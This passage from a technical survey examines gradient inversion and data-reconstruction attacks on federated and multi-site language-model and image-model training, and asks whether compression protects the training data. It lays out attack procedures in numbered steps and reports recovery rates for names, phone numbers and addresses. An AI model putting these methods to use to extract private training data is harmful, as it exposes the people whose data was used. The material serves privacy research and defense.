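3. She computes the gradient each candidate would produce and picks the one that best matches the observed gradient. She subtracts its estimated contribution and repeats this until she has as many sentences as the batch.

Li and Li tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and a hidden dimension of 4,096. They used batches of 16 film reviews, each up to 512 tokens long, so a batch could contain 8,192 tokens, twice the hidden dimension. On ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the recovered and original texts share in the same order, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER 31.6. DAGER recovered a single long review almost perfectly, so the difficulty came from mixing several long texts.

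An attacker with a ROUGE-L score of 76.4 may have recovered most of the words of every review but no complete review, so the score isn't the percentage of reviews she got right. Because she favors fluent sentences, she can also fill gaps with plausible words that weren't in the original.

Shrikanth and colleagues set a stricter standard in November 2026, counting a text only if every token was correct. Their attacker is a participant in federated learning who receives the average gradient and removes her own share, but an eavesdropper with the average and the current weights could use the same method:

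1. She lists the tokens in the batch from the gradient of the embedding table.
2. She builds candidate sentences one token at a time. The output table helps her choose the next token, because the gradient of a token's row includes the model's internal state just before each place where that token occurred. She also favors fluent text.
3. She checks each candidate by computing the gradient it would produce. If the sentence really was in the batch, its gradient should be present at about the same strength for several of its tokens. She requires at least three matches, including one near the end.
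4. She subtracts the gradients of all the sentences she has accepted and starts again on what is left.

One test used Pythia-160M, which has a hidden dimension of 768, and 128 short film-review texts totaling about 2,048 tokens. The first pass found 51 texts. Subtracting them exposed others, and seven more passes found another 49, for a total of 100 out of 128. Across all tests, the attack recovered up to 80.2 percent of texts exactly from batches with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. It also needs little compute, taking 11 to 19 minutes on one GPU for batches of 64 texts.

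Part of this success depends on how Pythia and GPT-J are built. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, which processes each token separately. In these two models, the first MLP receives the token's own vector without any context, so the attacker can calculate the MLP's internal values for every token in the vocabulary. This step is limited by whether the number of different tokens in the batch exceeds the MLP's width, which is typically four times the hidden dimension. The batch of 2,048 tokens contained only 921 different ones.

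Most current language models, including the Llama family, run attention first and feed the result to the MLP, which removes this advantage. Shrikanth and colleagues tried a reduced version of the attack on GPT-2, which has this design. Over twelve tests, the attack accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them correct, and recovered nothing from batches of 512 texts. On Mistral-7B, a larger model of the same kind, it recovered 7 of 32 texts.

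Even on Pythia, the attack weakens as the batch grows. With 512 texts of eight tokens each, it recovered a little over 40 percent, and recovery fell towards zero in larger batches. The attack also made errors on longer texts. The researchers report that every sentence it accepted in their main tests was correct, but only two thirds were correct when the texts were emails of up to 96 tokens.

In the same experiments, spreading the texts across more workers made little difference to recovery. Recovery was 43.2 percent when the researchers reached 512 texts by adding workers and 40.8 percent when they did so by giving each worker more texts.

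In Shrikanth and colleagues' comparison, DAGER and SOMP recovered no sentence exactly, even in batches below the limit, which seems to conflict with the earlier results. The scoring explains much of this for DAGER. DAGER can't find the last token of a text, which the model never takes as input, so even an otherwise perfect text counts as a failure, and the same output could score above 99 on word overlap and zero on exact recovery. The researchers also stopped any search that exceeded ten million steps and counted it as zero. They had no access to the original SOMP program, so they wrote their own version. The zeros therefore don't show that the older attacks reveal nothing.

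### Why image studies disagree

Results for images vary more. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94.7 percent of the images in batches of 128 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* reports that attacks on modern ImageNet classifiers mostly fail even on a single image.

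Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi start with the division method, which recovers an image from an output that is active only for that image. They then subtract the image's contribution from the whole gradient. Suppose one output is active only for image A, another for A and B, and a third for B and C. The attacker recovers A by division and subtracts it. The second output's gradient now contains only B's contribution, so she can recover B and then C in the same way. Before each subtraction, she runs the candidate image through the model and checks that it would have produced the observed gradient, because subtracting a wrong image would corrupt every later recovery.

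This works until no remaining output is active for just one unrecovered image. In the passive version of the attack, recovery on ImageNet fell from 99.7 percent for batches of 64 to 17.5 percent for 256 and 0.7 percent for 1,024. Recovery also varies with the data. With batches of 128, the attack recovered every image from CIFAR-100, a set of small color photographs, but fewer than 2 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST.

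The feasibility study tested gradient matching under conditions that favored the attacker, including the correct label, repeated attempts and a target image chosen because it seemed vulnerable. Of five modern classifiers, only Swin-T yielded a partly recognizable picture, and adding one more image to the batch reduced the result almost entirely to noise. The attack failed completely on three object detectors when they computed gradients as in normal training.

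To find out why, the researchers moved in small steps from random noise towards the real image and compared each step with ten random ones of the same size. In 88 to 97 percent of comparisons for the three detectors, at least one random step improved the match more than the step towards the real image did. An attacker starting from noise would therefore have almost nothing to guide her. For two of the classifiers, moving towards the real image did look promising, but the attack still failed, perhaps because many different images produce similar gradients.

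The two studies can both be right because they tested different things.

| | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two layers; the first has 1,000 outputs and receives the raw image | Modern deep classifiers and object detectors |
| Weights | Random | Trained, for the ImageNet classifiers |
| Attack | Exact division and subtraction | Gradual matching, starting from noise |
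| Result | 94.7 percent of 128 images | Part of one image from one classifier; nothing useful from two images |

Small design choices can matter as much as the batch size. The feasibility study compared two versions of the older classifier ResNet18 that differ in whether normalization (rescaling the values inside the network) comes before or after each convolution. With batches of 16 small images, the attack produced recognizable pictures from one version and nothing meaningful from the other. The attack worked poorly against SwinV2-T with full-size photographs, but it worked well once the researchers adapted the model to small ones.

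Neither study provides much evidence about language models, which don't begin with a layer like the one Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi attacked. The feasibility study also left out text, exact methods and attackers who use a separate model of what realistic images look like. The DAGER, SOMP and Pythia results are therefore better guides to what an eavesdropper could learn from a language model's gradients.

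### Pretraining and fine-tuning batches

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with a hidden dimension of 16,384 on batches of 4 million tokens. Each batch is about 244 times the limit of the span test (4,000,000 / 16,384). Even an attack that worked at four times the hidden dimension would cover only 65,536 tokens, about 1/61 of the batch. The largest batches that Shrikanth and colleagues tried also had 65,536 tokens in total.

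The gap between the batch's token count and the MLP's width looks smaller if only distinct tokens are counted. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a batch can contain at most about twice as many distinct tokens as a 65,536-wide MLP has hidden units. Repetition then becomes the main problem, because a token such as "the" would occur more than a hundred thousand times and the gradient would combine all those contexts into a single vector.

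An eavesdropper can learn little about a batch this large from the list of tokens in the embedding gradient, because most common tokens would appear in every such batch.

This protection holds in practice but has not been proven. The gradient of a model with 100 billion weights contains 25,000 numbers for each token in a batch of 4 million tokens, so it could still hold enough information to identify the text. Rounding would destroy some of that information, and no known method can extract the rest at this scale. But the limit of known attacks has already moved once, between DAGER and the attack on Pythia, and an eavesdropper can store gradients until better methods exist.

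Fine-tuning batches can fall well below the limit. A batch of 16 texts with 256 tokens each has 4,096 tokens, half the hidden dimension of a model with d = 8,192. Fine-tuning data is also more likely to be private, and if the run started from a published model, the eavesdropper can often reconstruct the weights she needs for the attack by replaying the updates.

Averaging weakens even attacks that sabotage the model. When Sami and colleagues attacked LoRA fine-tuning in this way, they recovered 98 to 100 percent of the tokens in batches of eight texts, but only about half of those in batches of 64.

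### Rare and repeated examples

Averaging gradients over a batch doesn't protect every example equally. If a token occurs once in the batch and the model has a separate input embedding table, the gradient of that token's row comes from one position in one text. The gradient for a common token sums contributions from many positions, which the attacker has to separate. Rare tokens therefore give her cleaner evidence about the text around them, even in a large batch.

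Models often split rare names into common tokens, but an attacker can still recover short texts with distinctive content in full. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and a street address exactly from one gradient averaged over 128 texts from the emails of the energy company Enron.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also found that their attack recovered unusual images first, because they activated outputs that few other images did. In one batch of 256, it recovered 61 images, mostly unusual ones, before it stopped. An average recovery rate can therefore understate the risk to people whose data is unusual.

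When different sentences share many tokens, their contexts are difficult to separate and recovery gets harder. Repeating a whole sequence within a batch has the opposite effect, because each copy adds the same gradient. Ten copies among 1,000 sequences raise that sequence's weight in the average gradient from 0.1 to 1 percent, without adding any directions beyond those of the first copy. Text that reappears in later batches also gives the attacker more chances to recover it, each time mixed with different sequences. These studies didn't measure the effect of duplicates separately, so it is unclear how much duplicates would help the attacker in a batch of millions of tokens.

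An attacker who already suspects that a particular text is in the training data can skip the search for candidates and only check whether that text's gradient is present. This check might work in larger batches than full recovery does, though Shrikanth and colleagues used it only as part of their full attack.

### Reading updates before they are averaged

An eavesdropper who can read each site's gradient separately can attack the batch one site at a time. Suppose eight sites fine-tune a model with a hidden dimension of 8,192 on a combined batch of 32,768 tokens. The averaged gradient covers four times as many tokens as the limit allows. Each site's own gradient covers only 4,096 tokens, which is half the limit, so DAGER could in principle recover the text of all eight sites.

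An eavesdropper who taps a site's link to a hub gets that site's complete gradient, unless the sites use cryptography that reveals only the sum of their gradients. On one link of a four-site ring, only the first message of each all-reduce comes from a single site, so an eavesdropper there gets that site's own gradient for a quarter of the weights. Whether that is enough to recover individual examples depends on which parts of the model the quarter covers.

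She can also subtract what she knows. If G is the average over c sites and G₁ is one site's gradient, the average over the other sites is

(cG − G₁) / (c − 1).

When two sites average their gradients, anyone who can read the average and one site's gradient can calculate the other's exactly. Two organizations that train a model together this way can therefore each calculate the other's gradient.

Splitting a large pretraining run across sites doesn't shrink each site's batch enough to help an eavesdropper much. If eight sites share a batch of 4 million tokens, each processes 500,000, still about 31 times the hidden dimension of 16,384. The developer would need at least 245 sites to bring each one's share below the hidden dimension. Within a site, a single processor may handle only one sequence of a few thousand tokens at a time, and its gradient would be far easier to invert. But the site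 normally sums its processors' gradients before sending anything over a long-distance link, so an attacker would need access to its internal network to read the individual gradients.

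## What does an update built from many local steps reveal about the data?

An update built from hundreds of local steps on new text reveals much less about individual examples than a gradient does. The known attacks on multi-step updates work when a participant trains repeatedly on a small data set, which is common in federated learning and fine-tuning but not in pretraining. An eavesdropper can still learn something about the kind of text a site trained on. If she has rebuilt the weights, she can also look for text the model has memorized.

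### Why a pseudo-gradient is harder to invert

Suppose a site starts a round with weights w₀ and takes H local steps of plain gradient descent at learning rate α. Its pseudo-gradient is

Δ = w₀ − w_H = α(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_H),

where each g is the gradient of one batch at the weights the site had reached by then. The eavesdropper may know w₀ and w_H, but she never sees the weights in between. To test a guess about batch 300, she needs weights that depend on the 299 batches before it.

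Hidden weights alone don't always protect the data. In the earlier example of a layer with two inputs, the input (2, 3) gave a gradient of (−4, −6) for the weights and −2 for the bias. With α = 0.01, one step changes the weights from 0.5 and −0.2 to 0.54 and −0.14, and the bias from 0.1 to 0.12. A second step on the same example has a gradient of (−2.88, −4.32) for the weights and −1.44 for the bias. The two gradients add up to (−6.88, −10.32) for the weights and −3.44 for the bias, and dividing the weight total by the bias total still gives (2, 3). If the second step had used a different example, the division would have given a mixture of the two inputs.

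AdamW, which DiLoCo sites normally use, removes more information because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. On its first step, with empty running averages, it would move both weights and the bias in this example by the same amount, so dividing the weight changes by the bias change would give (1, 1) instead of (2, 3). Later steps depend on running averages that stay inside the site, so the eavesdropper can't simply reverse the rescaling.

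The amount of text is an even larger obstacle. A site that takes 500 steps of 4 million tokens each combines 2 billion tokens into one pseudo-gradient, about 122,000 times a hidden dimension of 16,384. For a model with 100 billion weights, the pseudo-gradient contains 50 numbers per token, compared with 25,000 for a gradient from a single batch. Fifty 16-bit numbers can encode more than enough information to identify a token, so this count doesn't rule out recovery, but no known attack can separate anywhere near 2 billion tokens.

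### Finding a surrogate between the start and the end

An attacker could treat the whole update as one gradient at the starting weights and apply gradient matching, but the match gets worse with more local steps. She could instead simulate the local training on guessed data and adjust the data until the simulation reproduces the update. The simulation takes a lot of memory. Zhu and colleagues estimated that simulating 250 steps on 50 small images would need 102 GB, even for a small classifier.

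Their 2023 attack avoids the simulation by looking for a single surrogate model on the straight line between the two known sets of weights:

ŵ = a·w₀ + (1 − a)·w_H, with a between 0 and 1.

1. The attacker makes up a set of images and starts with a = 0.5.
2. She computes the gradient these images would produce at ŵ.
3. She compares its direction with that of the real update, w₀ − w_H.
4. She adjusts the images and a together to bring the directions closer, and repeats from step 2.

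The surrogate doesn't have to be a model the site passed through. If training follows a curve, the gradient may point to one side of the straight line at the start and to the other side at the end, so somewhere in between it points along the line. Zhu and colleagues proved that such a point exists for a model with two weights, under certain conditions. It need not exist for a larger model, but in their tests with 50 images, more than 90 percent of each gradient's length lay in a single plane. After 50 passes over the images, the cosine similarity between the gradient and the update (1 means the same direction) was 0.87 at one end of the line and 0.98 at the best point on it.

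Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, is higher when a recovered image matches the original more closely. Below about 18 dB, the images look corrupted. With 50 images from CIFAR-100, the attack scored 21.7 dB after 100 local steps and 18.3 dB after 250. With 50 handwritten characters from the FEMNIST data set, it scored 20.1 dB after 250 steps. The attacker needed the number of images and the weights before and after training, and the researchers assumed that she had already recovered the labels.

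In some tests, the simulation method matched the update more closely than the surrogate did but produced worse images. Zhu and colleagues suggest that different data sets may lead from the same starting weights to the same final weights. If so, even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the attacker had found the real data.

One gradient generally can't represent a whole path, so later attacks average more than one. *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lets the surrogate leave the straight line and averages the gradients at two points, which improved the images by 4.65 dB on CIFAR-100. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) averages the gradients at seven points along a curve. Its comparison on CIFAR-100 includes an earlier form of NL-SME that used one point on a curve.

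| Where the attacker computes the gradient | PSNR after 100 steps | PSNR after 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| At the starting weights | 15.0 dB | 12.3 dB |
| At one point on a straight line | 21.9 dB | 18.3 dB |
| At one point on a curve | 25.8 dB | 20.3 dB |
| At seven points on a curve | 26.5 dB | 23.2 dB |

So 250 local steps, which almost defeated the 2023 attack, no longer protect these images. But the models were small, with two convolutional layers and two ordinary ones, and the sites used plain gradient descent.

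### Filling in the missing models

*Approximate and Weighted Data Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning* (Song, Wang and Zuazua, 2023) describes another attack, which estimates the weights that the attacker didn't see. The participant makes several passes over its data and reshuffles it each time. The attacker doesn't know the order, so she can't repeat the training exactly. Instead, she assumes that each weight changed by the same amount in every pass. If a weight went from 1.00 to 0.84 in eight passes, she estimates that it was 0.98 after the first. She then simulates only that first pass, adjusting her guessed images until they produce the estimated change. When she compares the simulated change with the estimated one, she counts some layers more than others.

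Song and colleagues tried this on full-size ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet18. In the largest test, the participant trained on 128 images for 64 passes of four batches each, or 256 steps. The recovered images averaged 11.8 dB. The main shapes and the kind of object were often recognizable, but the image quality was well below what Zhu and colleagues would call uncorrupted. The learning rate was only 0.0001, which helps the attacker because small steps are more likely to form a nearly straight path.

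Comparing these step counts with DiLoCo's 500 is misleading, because the participant in the largest test used the same 128 images in every pass, while a site in a pretraining run normally reads new text at every step. *Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (Kronqvist and Olsson, 2025) ran the surrogate attack on groups of eight CIFAR-10 images, and its results suggest that changing the data between steps weakens the attack more than repeating steps on the same data. A single step on all eight images gave 20.7 dB. Twenty steps on all eight together lowered this only to 20.2 dB, while eight steps on one image each lowered it to 19.9 dB. Twenty passes of single-image steps, 160 steps in all, gave 16.6 dB. The attack also got worse as the participant used more images, and in later rounds of training.

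More local steps sometimes help the attacker. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes attacks on image models that participants fine-tuned with LoRA, using 16 images and up to eight local steps. One of the attacks improved as the number of steps grew.

### Recovering text after several passes

Text attacks still work well after repeated training on a small data set. DAGER tests whether a token's vector lies in the span of the gradient, and the sum of gradients from several steps stays in that span as long as the token vectors stay nearly the same. In most of their tests with several local passes, Petrov and colleagues recovered the text almost exactly. A high learning rate reduced recovery more than extra passes did, because it changes the token vectors during training.

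Li and Li found much the same when they tested SOMP on GPT-2 with film reviews in batches of four. The recovered text's ROUGE-1 score was 99.1 after two passes and 95.7 after twenty. After ten passes, it was 95.3 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 99.8 at 0.00001. A developer who fine-tunes on a few texts shouldn't count on several local passes to hide them.

The span argument assumes plain gradient steps and can fail with AdamW. In the earlier example, a batch containing "cat" (1, 2, 0) and "sat" (0, 1, 1) produced gradient columns of (1, 4, 2) and (3, 5, −1). A first AdamW step keeps little more than the signs, so the columns become multiples of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). Every mixture of these has equal first and second numbers. Neither "cat" nor "sat" does, so the test rejects both real tokens. A more tolerant attack might still find useful traces, especially in a larger model with many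 more columns. The image studies have not settled this either, and Zhu and colleagues list Adam as a subject for further work.

Whichever optimizer the site uses, a DiLoCo round of pretraining exceeds the span test's token limit within its first step.

### Finding similar text instead

An eavesdropper who can't recover the original text may still find out roughly what it was like. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SELECT, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning and picks public texts that would have caused a similar change.

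1. The attacker collects a large pool of public text. If the model is a classifier, she uses the fine-tuned version to label each text.
2. She creates several artificial models on the straight line between the two versions.
3. She computes the gradient of each text at these models, using only the last layer to save time.
4. She picks texts one by one so that training on all of them together would move the weights from the first version towards the second.

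Choosing each text separately works badly because the highest-scoring texts tend to be alike. Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 AG News articles, each on one of four topics. SELECT then chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The researchers trained a new model on each set and compared the results. They did the same with two other classification tasks, and with a 3-billion-weight Llama model they had fine-tuned on ordinary documents.

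| Task and measure | Random public text | Text chosen by SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 topics), accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative reviews), accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama, perplexity (lower is better) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The selected text worked well as a substitute, but it wasn't especially similar to the original. On AG News, a measure of the distance in meaning between the two data sets was 1.07 for SELECT, only slightly lower than the 1.11 for random text. Replacing all the selected texts with real ones lowered it to 0.685. For one model, a Llama with 1 billion weights, a much simpler method did nearly as well as SELECT. Picking the texts that the fine-tuned model predicted best gave a perplexity of 2.63, compared with 2.61 for SELECT.

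SELECT's choices became more accurate and closer to the original as the proportion of real training data in the pool rose. The method might therefore help someone confirm that a developer had used a particular public collection.

Unlike the inversion attacks, SELECT doesn't depend on plain gradient descent. With the 1-billion-weight model, it reached a perplexity of 1.97 when the original training used plain gradient descent, 2.15 with Adam and 2.44 with AdamW. Random text gave 3.42 in each case.

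A DiLoCo pseudo-gradient is also the difference between two versions of a model, so an eavesdropper with the starting weights could apply SELECT to each round's update, or to each site's update if she can read the sites' messages separately. She might learn, for example, that one site was training mainly on code. But Morris and colleagues used 10,000 fine-tuning texts of at most 64 tokens each, and did not try to identify the contents of a pretraining round with billions of tokens. SELECT also can't produce a text that isn't in the pool.

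The input embedding table may offer a simpler clue about a site's data. If a token never occurs in the site's text, AdamW either leaves that token's row unchanged or shrinks the whole row by the same proportion through weight decay. In a model with separate input and output tables, an eavesdropper could look for such rows and perhaps infer that the site had used no text in a certain language.

### Comparing what two versions write

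An eavesdropper who has two complete versions of the model can also compare their predictions. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes running a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same text, then listing the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. The list suggests what the fine-tuning was for.

A related method generates text while exaggerating the difference between the two models. In a common form of the calculation, the score of each possible next token is

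p_new × (p_new / p_old)^β,

where the p's are the probabilities that the two models give the token, and β sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose fine-tuning raised one token's probability from 0.02 to 0.10, while another stayed at 0.30. With β = 1, the first scores 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 and the second 0.30, so the first now wins. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) reports that this approach can recover fine-tuning content word for word, without access to the weights. That result concerns narrow fine-tuning, where all the data pushes the model towards the same subject. A round of pretraining pushes it in many directions at once, so its individual texts should be much harder to bring out.

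### Memorized text and earlier versions of the model

Language models can memorize parts of their training text and repeat them exactly. An eavesdropper who has rebuilt the weights can give the model the beginning of a suspected text and see how it continues. She doesn't have to invert any update, and because she has her own copy of the model, nobody can limit or monitor her attempts.

Replaying the run gives her every intermediate version of the model, and an earlier version may reveal more than the final one. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, simulated federated fine-tuning with 100 participants, 20 of whom took part in each round. Some participants' data contained invented phone numbers, card numbers and addresses. Memorization of these secrets was strongest in rounds when the participants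 who held them took part, and it faded in between. Querying the versions from those rounds recovered more secrets than querying the final model.

The researchers then made the leak worse by editing their own copies of the intermediate models. Unusual text mainly changed certain weights in the later layers, so they exaggerated those changes before querying the models. With Gemma, a model of 2 billion weights, they recovered 125 of 200 secrets, or 63 percent, without interfering with training. An eavesdropper who had the same intermediate models could do this too. The best result, 71 percent, required a participant who tampered with training and a server that helped.

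These figures probably overstate the danger for ordinary text. The attacker knew the words that came before each secret and could count any of three answers as correct. The researchers also repeated the secrets up to 50 times in some versions of the data. On real Enron emails, editing the models without interfering in the training worked little better than querying the intermediate versions.

Later versions of a model can leak more than earlier ones. *TRAP* (2026) compared small language models at the point where they performed best on new text with the same models after further training on the same data. Across 35 setups, each direct measure of how much the secrets leaked was worse after the further training in 91 to 94 percent of cases. The two findings are consistent if a model's memory of a text fades when training on that text stops and grows when it continues. The final model may then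 be the best one to query after fine-tuning with many passes, while a text that appeared once, early in pretraining, may be easier to find in a version from soon afterwards.

An eavesdropper gains a further advantage if she can work out each site's private model from its uncompressed pseudo-gradient. Rashid and colleagues got 6 to 8 percent better results when the server gave them the victims' own models instead of the shared one.

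If she has a particular text in mind, she can check whether it suddenly became easier to predict between two versions of the model. Rashid and colleagues used a similar test, comparing the probability of each secret under a victim's model and a reference model. In their strongest attack on BERT, the test correctly identified 61 percent of the secrets. A DiLoCo round covering 2 billion tokens would be a much harder case, because the effect of a text that occurs once is mixed with the effects of everything else the model learned in that round. No one appears to have measured how often such a text could be found.

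## Does compressing or withholding part of an update protect the data?

Compression makes training data harder to recover but doesn't guarantee that the data is safe. It removes detail that an attacker might need to tell one example from another, though it can't hide the shared weights. Many attacks fail as a result, but at least one image attack still works when each value has only one to three bits. Withholding part of an update helps only if the attacker needs that part, and some attacks need very little of the update.

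### Early evidence for compression as a defense

*Deep Leakage from Gradients*, which introduced gradient matching in 2019, also tested ways to stop it. One was to set the smallest values in the gradient to zero. Removing 1 to 10 percent of the values barely affected the recovered images. At 20 percent the images had obvious flaws, and beyond that they were unrecognizable. Training can still work with more than 99 percent of the values removed if sites use error feedback, so the paper recommended compression as a practical defense.

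Rounding looked less promising. Rounding to either of the two common 16-bit formats did not stop the attack. Rounding to 8-bit integers did, but it lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 76.3 to 53.7 percent.

Later papers on defenses, including *PRECODE* (2021) and *Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient Inversion* (2022), repeated these findings. Their argument was that a compressed gradient contains less information, so it should reveal less. But the 2019 attack was easy to stop. Even without compression, it worked only on batches of up to eight images of at most 64 × 64 pixels.

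### Recovering images from one to three bits per value

*Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2022) showed that a better attack could succeed where the old one failed.

1. She stores her guessed image at a quarter of its width and height, which leaves 3,072 numbers to find instead of 49,152.
2. She enlarges the guess, runs it through the model and computes the update it would produce.
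3. She adjusts the small version until this update is close to the compressed one she observed.
4. She sharpens the result with a neural network that she has trained on public photographs.

The participant trained on a batch of 16 photographs for five local passes, and the attacker knew the labels. The researchers tried two kinds of 3-bit rounding and also top-k sparsification, which removed 95 percent of the values. In each case, the recovered images looked similar to the originals.

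For these three compressors, the attacker compared updates exactly as she would have without compression. She succeeded because she had fewer numbers to find and knew what photographs usually look like. The images were blurry without the sharpening step and unrecognizable without the smaller representation.

The researchers did adapt the comparison for 1-bit updates, which contain only the sign of each value. A small change to the guess usually leaves every sign the same, so the attacker can't tell which way to adjust it. They therefore replaced the sign of her own update, g′, with tanh, a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1, and minimized

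‖tanh(g′) − sign(g)‖²,

where g is the real update. The results showed the main objects and the structure of the background.

These tests used fairly small classifiers, and the sharpening network was trained on the same collection of photographs as the targets. It may also have added plausible details that weren't in the originals. But the sharpened images still revealed what the participant's photographs showed. The earlier studies would have led a developer to think this was impossible.

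### Evidence that compression still helps

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning*, came to the opposite conclusion. They studied top-k sparsification and PowerSGD, a form of low-rank compression. Their attacker looks for an image x that minimizes

1 − cos(∇L(x), g),

where ∇L(x) is the gradient for the guessed image, g is the gradient she observed, and cos is their cosine similarity. Without compression, the real image brings this to zero. Compression changes the direction of g, so even the real image no longer matches it perfectly. The researchers argue that the attack therefore fails to converge.

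The test used the classifier ResNet18, with ten images per setting. The table shows the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the recovered and original images, where 1 means identical.

| Compression | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.558 | 0.869 |
| PowerSGD, rank 1 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.071 |
| Top-k, same compression as rank 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| PowerSGD, rank 50 | 0.134 | 0.048 | 0.613 |
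| Top-k, same compression as rank 50 | 0.026 | 0.076 | 0.172 |

Compression clearly weakened this attack, especially at the strongest settings. But the attack was already unreliable on CIFAR-10 without compression, with a standard deviation of 0.223. Low similarity scores can also be misleading. The images that Yue and colleagues recovered from signs alone had an average SSIM of only 0.37, but their contents were recognizable.

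Li, Wu and colleagues also tried membership inference, which tests whether an example was in the training data. In most settings, compression barely changed its success rate. They suggest that these tests may be too insensitive to measure privacy. Another explanation is that the tests examined the trained model's predictions instead of the messages. Compression is meant to produce a model almost as good as one trained without it, so the model's predictions may contain just as much evidence of the training data.

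### An attacker who allows for the compression

The convergence argument applies only to an attacker who compares the uncompressed gradient of her guess with the compressed gradient she intercepted. She could instead compress her guess's gradient in the same way before comparing the two. If the compression is deterministic, as top-k is, the real image again gives an exact match.

In the earlier example of a layer with two inputs, the real input was (2, 3), and its gradient was −4 and −6 for the weights and −2 for the bias. Suppose the site sends only the two values largest in magnitude, so an attacker who knows the weights and the target sees (−4, −6, 0). The input (5, 7.5) would give a gradient of (−4, −6, −0.8), which also becomes (−4, −6, 0) when the smallest value is dropped.

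| Guess | Squared distance without compressing the guess | Squared distance after compressing it |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3), the real input | 4 | 0 |
| (5, 7.5) | 0.64 | 0 |

An attacker who ignores the compression prefers the wrong input. If she accounts for it, both inputs fit the compressed update perfectly, and no others do. She might then be able to choose between them if she knows what realistic inputs look like.

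Low-rank compression sometimes removes nothing from the gradient. If a batch contains 30 tokens, an attention matrix's gradient has at most 30 independent directions, so PowerSGD with rank 50 can reproduce it exactly, apart from rounding. An attacker could then use DAGER as usual. If the batch had more tokens than the compression rank, DAGER's strict test would fail, as it does with low-rank fine-tuning.

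No one appears to have repeated the 2024 experiments with an attacker who accounts for the compression. The results are good evidence that compression weakens ordinary gradient matching, but they don't show that the compressed updates are safe. *CENSOR* (2025), a paper on another defense, likewise notes that removing small gradient values doesn't always stop existing attacks.

### Text at low precision

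Tests on language models have covered much milder compression than sites now use. At 16 bits, DAGER worked on two Llama models but failed on Gemma, where TIGER still recovered most of the text. Kalikman and colleagues also tested TIGER on an encoder, a model in which every token's vector depends on the whole text. BF16 lowered TIGER's score there from 72.2 to 65.5.

Some methods for training across sites send only 1 to 4 bits per value. No published study appears to have tried DAGER or TIGER at these precisions, and Kalikman and colleagues list compression among the defenses they didn't evaluate. The 16-bit results are a poor guide to lower precisions, because rounding to BF16 changes a value by at most about 0.4 percent, whereas rounding to a 4-bit format that stores only the sign and the nearest power of two can change it by up to a third.

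Experiments with noise suggest that an attacker could adapt to some of this damage. Petrov and colleagues modified DAGER to average its distance test over several layers instead of relying on a strict limit at one layer. They added random noise to GPT-2's gradients for one film-review sentence at a time. The modified attack scored 74.0 on word overlap with a noise level of 0.00001, 20.7 with 0.0001 and 5.6 with 0.0005. However, rounding errors aren't random noise, and someone who knows the rounding rule can work out the range that contains each original value.

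Even the signs of the gradient can narrow down the possible text. In the earlier example, "cat" was (1, 2, 0), "sat" was (0, 1, 1) and "dog" was (2, 0, 1). The batch contained "cat" and "sat", and the gradient columns were (1, 4, 2) and (3, 5, −1). If the attacker sees only the signs, (+, +, +) and (+, +, −), DAGER's ordinary test rejects both real tokens. But if she also knows that the batch has two different tokens, she can check which pairs could have produced these signs. "Sat" and "dog" could not, because any mixture of them whose first two numbers are positive also has a positive third number. "Cat" and "sat" could, and so could "cat" and "dog". She therefore knows that "cat" was in the batch, but not which other token was.

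A real gradient has thousands of columns, which would rule out many more combinations. But the attacker would also have far more combinations to check, so it is unclear whether this approach would work on a useful amount of text.

Compression should do less to stop an attacker from listing the tokens in a batch, which can be identified from the non-zero gradient rows of a separate input embedding table. Rounding or top-k may set some of these rows to zero and shorten the list, but neither normally makes an unused token's row non-zero. With error feedback, a listed token might come from an earlier batch.

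### What the number of bits can rule out

A message of n bits can take only 2ⁿ different values, so no attack can extract more than n bits of information about the data from it. This limit is usually too high to protect the data. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. For a model with 100 billion weights and a batch of 4 million tokens, a gradient compressed to one bit per weight still contains 25,000 bits per token.

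With very strong compression, the message from a DiLoCo round of 2 billion tokens can be too small to encode an arbitrary sequence of that length. SparseLoCo's sparsest setting sends 32 of every 4,096 values, using about 14 bits for each: two for its size and sign and 12 for its position. For a model with 100 billion weights, the message contains about 10.9 billion bits, or 5.5 per token.

But real text isn't arbitrary, and a language model with a perplexity of 10 could encode it in about 3.3 bits per token, so the message could in principle still contain all of it. A limit on the total also doesn't protect any particular document, because even at 17 bits per token, 10.9 billion bits could encode about 640 million tokens in full.

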